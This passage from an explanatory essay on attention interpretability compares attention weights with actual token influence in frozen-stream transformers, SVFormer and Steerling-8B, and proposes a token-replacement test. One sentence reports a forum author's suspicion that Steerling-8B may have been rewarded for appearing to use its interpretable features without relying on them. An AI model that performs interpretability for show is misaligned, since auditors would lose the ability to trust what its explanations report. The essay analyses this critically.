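| "The film was not good" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| No "good" in the text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this unit favours a negative verdict, the model has detected the negation from the difference between two weights on the same word. The word "not" may get no weight from the end of the review. The attention maps would suggest that "good" led to the negative verdict. Only the embedding of "good" was moved, but the verdict depended on the word's context.

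This route carries little information. Kerce and Fox's TinyStories models have 36 heads, so the weights can pass on at most 36 numbers about a source's context to any one position. In an ordinary transformer of the same shape, each head moves a value of 64 numbers, or 2,304 in total. But 36 numbers are enough to encode many simple facts, such as whether a word is negated or is the subject of its sentence.

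No published measurement seems to show how much trained models use the route. The sharpening test on Dual-Stream models offers a hint, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token can no longer send a finely graded signal. Sharpening raised the loss, as we would expect if the models relied on such signals, but overconfident predictions would also explain the increase.

A Backpack can also signal negation by shifting its weights between senses of "good". The shift is easier to notice there because no feed-forward network follows the sum and the list of contributions shows it.

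### Tokens that count only together

Feed-forward networks also combine several attended tokens, so the attention weights don't determine each token's share of the result. Suppose attention brings "New" and "York" to the last position, and a feed-forward unit should respond only to the city. It might compute $\max(0,\, x_{\text{New}} + x_{\text{York}} - 1)$, where each $x$ is 0.8 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. The output is then 0.6 when both words are present and 0 when only one is.

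Removing "New" loses the full 0.6, and so does removing "York", so the two effects add up to 1.2, twice the actual output. Giving each word 0.3 would make the shares add up, but neither word produces 0.3 by itself. For a unit $f$ and two inputs $a$ and $b$, the part that belongs to neither input alone is

$$f(a+b) - f(a) - f(b) + f(0).$$

This is zero for any linear function. Here it is 0.6, the unit's entire output.

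A frozen stream limits where this can happen. Values come only from embeddings, so no head can move a feed-forward network's output to another position. For a next-word prediction, only the feed-forward networks at the last position add to the final vector directly. Anything the model computes at earlier positions, such as the mark at "saw", can affect the prediction only through the attention weights.

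A reader could therefore split each logit into the current token's own embedding, the content that attention brought in, and the outputs of the last position's feed-forward networks, by holding the final normalisation factor fixed. If the feed-forward part were usually small, the attention weights and values would account for nearly all the content behind a prediction. Kerce and Fox leave the study of these networks' contribution for future work. In their paper on the Dual-Stream Transformer, they also write that further analysis is needed to explain why the model selects particular tokens and what the feed-forward networks do with them. That caveat is more accurate than their claim that attention patterns directly reveal which tokens influence each position.

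### True statements that are easy to misread

Despite these gaps, content influence still gives true and useful information. If a model summarises a report and gives the wrong date, the weights and values can show which date it fetched. In the "Tim" example, content influence correctly identifies where the model got the word "saw".

The guarantee also lets a reader rule out tokens. If a token has a negligible weight in every head at the last position of a frozen-stream model, attention brought almost none of its vector there. The same inference fails in an ordinary transformer, because another position could have picked up the token's content in an early layer and passed it on. Ruling out tokens may be the most valuable use of a frozen stream, because it requires no assumption about what the heads do.

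The weights alone are still not enough, because content can count against the answer it resembles. Lee and colleagues retrained their program for ranking tokens by frequency on more examples with tied counts. They also used a larger model and more data. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the new program answered 4, 1, 1. One head had correctly attended to both 3s and counted two of them. The classifier then multiplied that count by about −4.06 for the answer "3" and by 1.07 for the answer "1":

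| Contribution to the second answer | Score for "3" | Score for "1" |
|---|---|---|
| All other slots | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| Count of 3s | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

The 3s received full attention but lowered the score for "3". A reader looking at a map of the weights would infer that they raised it, while a list of signed contributions would show the decrease.

A more serious objection is that people who look at such a map usually want to know why the model gave its answer, and will mistake content influence for total influence. For example, an auditor might use the map to check whether a lending model uses applicants' first names. The name could have almost no weight at the position where the model decides and still change which other facts the model attends to, as the first "Tim" did. An auditor who relied on the map would then wrongly pass the model.

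The designers' own explanations make readers more likely to confuse the content a word contributes with its total influence. Hewitt and colleagues introduce Backpacks with the prompt "The CEO believes that", after which a model may favour "he". They infer that the bias comes from "CEO" because replacing the word with "nurse" reverses it. Replacing a word tests its total influence, whereas the contributions of sense vectors measure only content. In a Backpack, replacing "CEO" would change both the sense vectors and the weights on every other word.

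In an appendix on clinical, legal and financial uses, Kerce and Fox suggest that transparent heads could provide "auditable reasoning traces" for the EU's AI Act and for US medical device approval. In their sample explanation, one head tracked which word was more recent and another confirmed that the word was appropriate. The weights show which words those heads attended to, but not that either head performed the function described.

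The objection matters less for debugging than for auditing. A developer can follow up a misleading map with further tests, so a true but partial statement is a good place to start. An auditor usually needs to establish that something had no influence, which content influence can't show.

### The same restriction in larger models

The models with a frozen token stream have at most 29 million parameters. A larger test of the same restriction comes from research on memory use. A transformer that is generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, in what engineers call the KV cache. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, nearly halve this store with a model called SVFormer, in which every layer reuses the values of the first. With $A_n$ for the attention weights of layer $n$ and $V_1$ for the first layer's values, the weighted sum in every later layer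 is

$$U_n = A_n V_1.$$

SVFormer's first layer computes $V_1$ from the token embeddings, so every attention weight in the model multiplies a vector that comes from one token, as it does with a frozen stream. In the frozen mode, the sum of the two streams behaves like an ordinary residual stream, and only the values come from elsewhere. SVFormer is therefore close to a frozen-stream model with dense mixing, except that all its layers also share one value matrix. The same three gaps between weights and influence apply to it.

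Zhou and colleagues trained models with 82 million to 468 million parameters on about 20 billion tokens of varied text. SVFormer needed 12.2% more parameters to reach the same loss as an ordinary transformer. At 82 million parameters, the validation losses depended on the length of the training sequences:

| Sequence length | Ordinary transformer | SVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 2.739 | 2.774 |
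| 64,000 tokens | 2.753 | 2.749 |

At the shorter length, SVFormer's loss is 1.3% higher, which raises perplexity by about 3.6%. Kerce and Fox found a similar 1.6% increase in loss for freezing alone on TinyStories. The increase in loss from single-token values therefore stayed small on more varied text and in larger models.

The result at 64,000 tokens is less reassuring than it looks. Zhou and colleagues found that SVFormer learns faster at first but that the ordinary transformer always overtakes it eventually, and later when sequences are longer. A longer run might have reversed the order. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a similar effect. SVFormer was ahead by 0.033 at the lowest rate tested and behind by about 0.035 at the highest. Zhou and colleagues expect larger models to suit SVFormer because they need lower rates, but they did not test it above 468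 million parameters. (Their 1.6-billion-parameter model blended first-layer values with each layer's own, so its values were not limited to one token.)

A variant of SVFormer may be more useful for readable attention than SVFormer itself. In an eight-layer model, layers 6 to 8 reused the first layer's values, while layers 2 to 5 computed their own. The loss was 2.696, compared with 2.739 for the ordinary transformer, although the variant had three fewer value matrices. This arrangement was chosen after several were tried, so the gain may be slightly overstated. In layers 1, 6, 7 and 8, each weight multiplies a vector from a single token, but the other four layers still bring mixed content to the last position.

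*Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections* (2025) divides the heads instead of the layers. In its SkipV1Former, half of the value heads in every layer after the first come from layer 1, which reduces the KV cache by about 25%. Half of the heads in each later layer would then have weights that apply to single tokens. Both models were designed for efficiency, so they are evidence that the designs are feasible at larger sizes, but not that their attention maps are useful.

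The largest candidate among models built for attribution is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company claims that it can trace any token the model generates to the input context, to concepts that people understand, and to the training data. It also reports performance within the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B as a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens.

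Tracing a token to its context can require more than reading attention weights. A forum post discussing *Steerling-8B* describes an otherwise ordinary diffusion model whose final vectors pass through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features. This account is tentative, since the post's author invites corrections. If it is right, the model separates the features only after its attention layers have mixed the tokens, and attribution to input tokens would need a further calculation. The author also doubts that the features causally affect the model's decisions, since training may have rewarded the model for appearing to use them. Steerling-8B is therefore evidence that a company can build attribution into a large model, but not that token-to-token attention weights remain readable at that size.

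### Replacing tokens and comparing the results

The gaps described above are possibilities that the equations allow. How often they matter in a trained model is an empirical question, and a direct test would compare the weights with the effects of replacing tokens:

1. Run the model on a text and record the probability of its prediction, all the attention weights, and what attention adds to the prediction's logit from each token.
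2. Replace one token with another that keeps the text natural, such as "Ann" for "Tim". Record the change in the log-probability of the original prediction, which measures total influence.
3. Run the altered text again with the original attention weights held fixed. The change that remains is content influence, and the difference from step 2 is weight-setting influence.
4. Repeat this for every token and several replacements, then measure how well the weights and the contributions predict total influence.

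Deleting a token shifts the position of every later token, and replacing the token avoids this. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026), which measures how much parts of a model's written reasoning affect its final answer, replaces each span it tests with the same number of placeholder tokens. It tests spans instead of single tokens because spans take 5 to 10 runs per answer, while single tokens would take 200 to 500.

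A test that replaces tokens to measure their influence needs several replacements per token, because a placeholder is unnatural in the middle of a sentence and a real word brings its own influence. It should also replace some pairs of tokens together. In "Tim saw Sam. Tim", changing either "Tim" to "Ann" removes the reason to predict "saw", but changing both gives "Ann saw Sam. Ann", where "saw" is again the natural prediction. Single replacements would show that both tokens are important, but the joint replacement would show that only the match between them matters.

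The results would mean little without a comparison to an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, the raw first-layer weights already predicted the effects of replacing tokens about as well as attention rollout did. A frozen-stream model would have to do clearly better than such a baseline to be worth using. If its content contributions predicted total influence well on ordinary text, the objection about misreading would be much weaker. If they failed mainly on repeated patterns and pronouns, users would at least know when to distrust them.

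Experiments on other models come close. Jeanneret and colleagues removed and restored image patches on six datasets, using both black and blurred backgrounds. HiT's shares gave better results than its average attention weights in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but those tests don't check the size of any patch's share. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed value vectors in ordinary language models, their contribution measure did better than attention on both general web text and mathematics problems. Zeroing a value leaves the token's key in place in that layer, so this mainly tests content.

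No one appears to have published the replacement test for a model with a frozen token stream. Kerce and Fox came close when they swapped "key" and "box" in their prompts, but they recorded the attention weights, not the change in the model's predictions. Kerce measured predictions after switching off heads, but left the text unchanged.

The computation needed to test single-token replacements can hardly be the obstacle. Kerce and Fox's pronoun set has 13 prompts, typically about a dozen tokens long. Trying five replacements for each token would take roughly 800 short runs of an 18.5-million-parameter model, or twice that with the fixed-weight runs. For one of the Transformer Programs, most of the runs have already been done. Lee and colleagues ran their retrained counting models on every input of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. Replacing one symbol in any of those inputs gives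 another input in the same set, so comparing the recorded outputs would show the effect of every single-symbol replacement.
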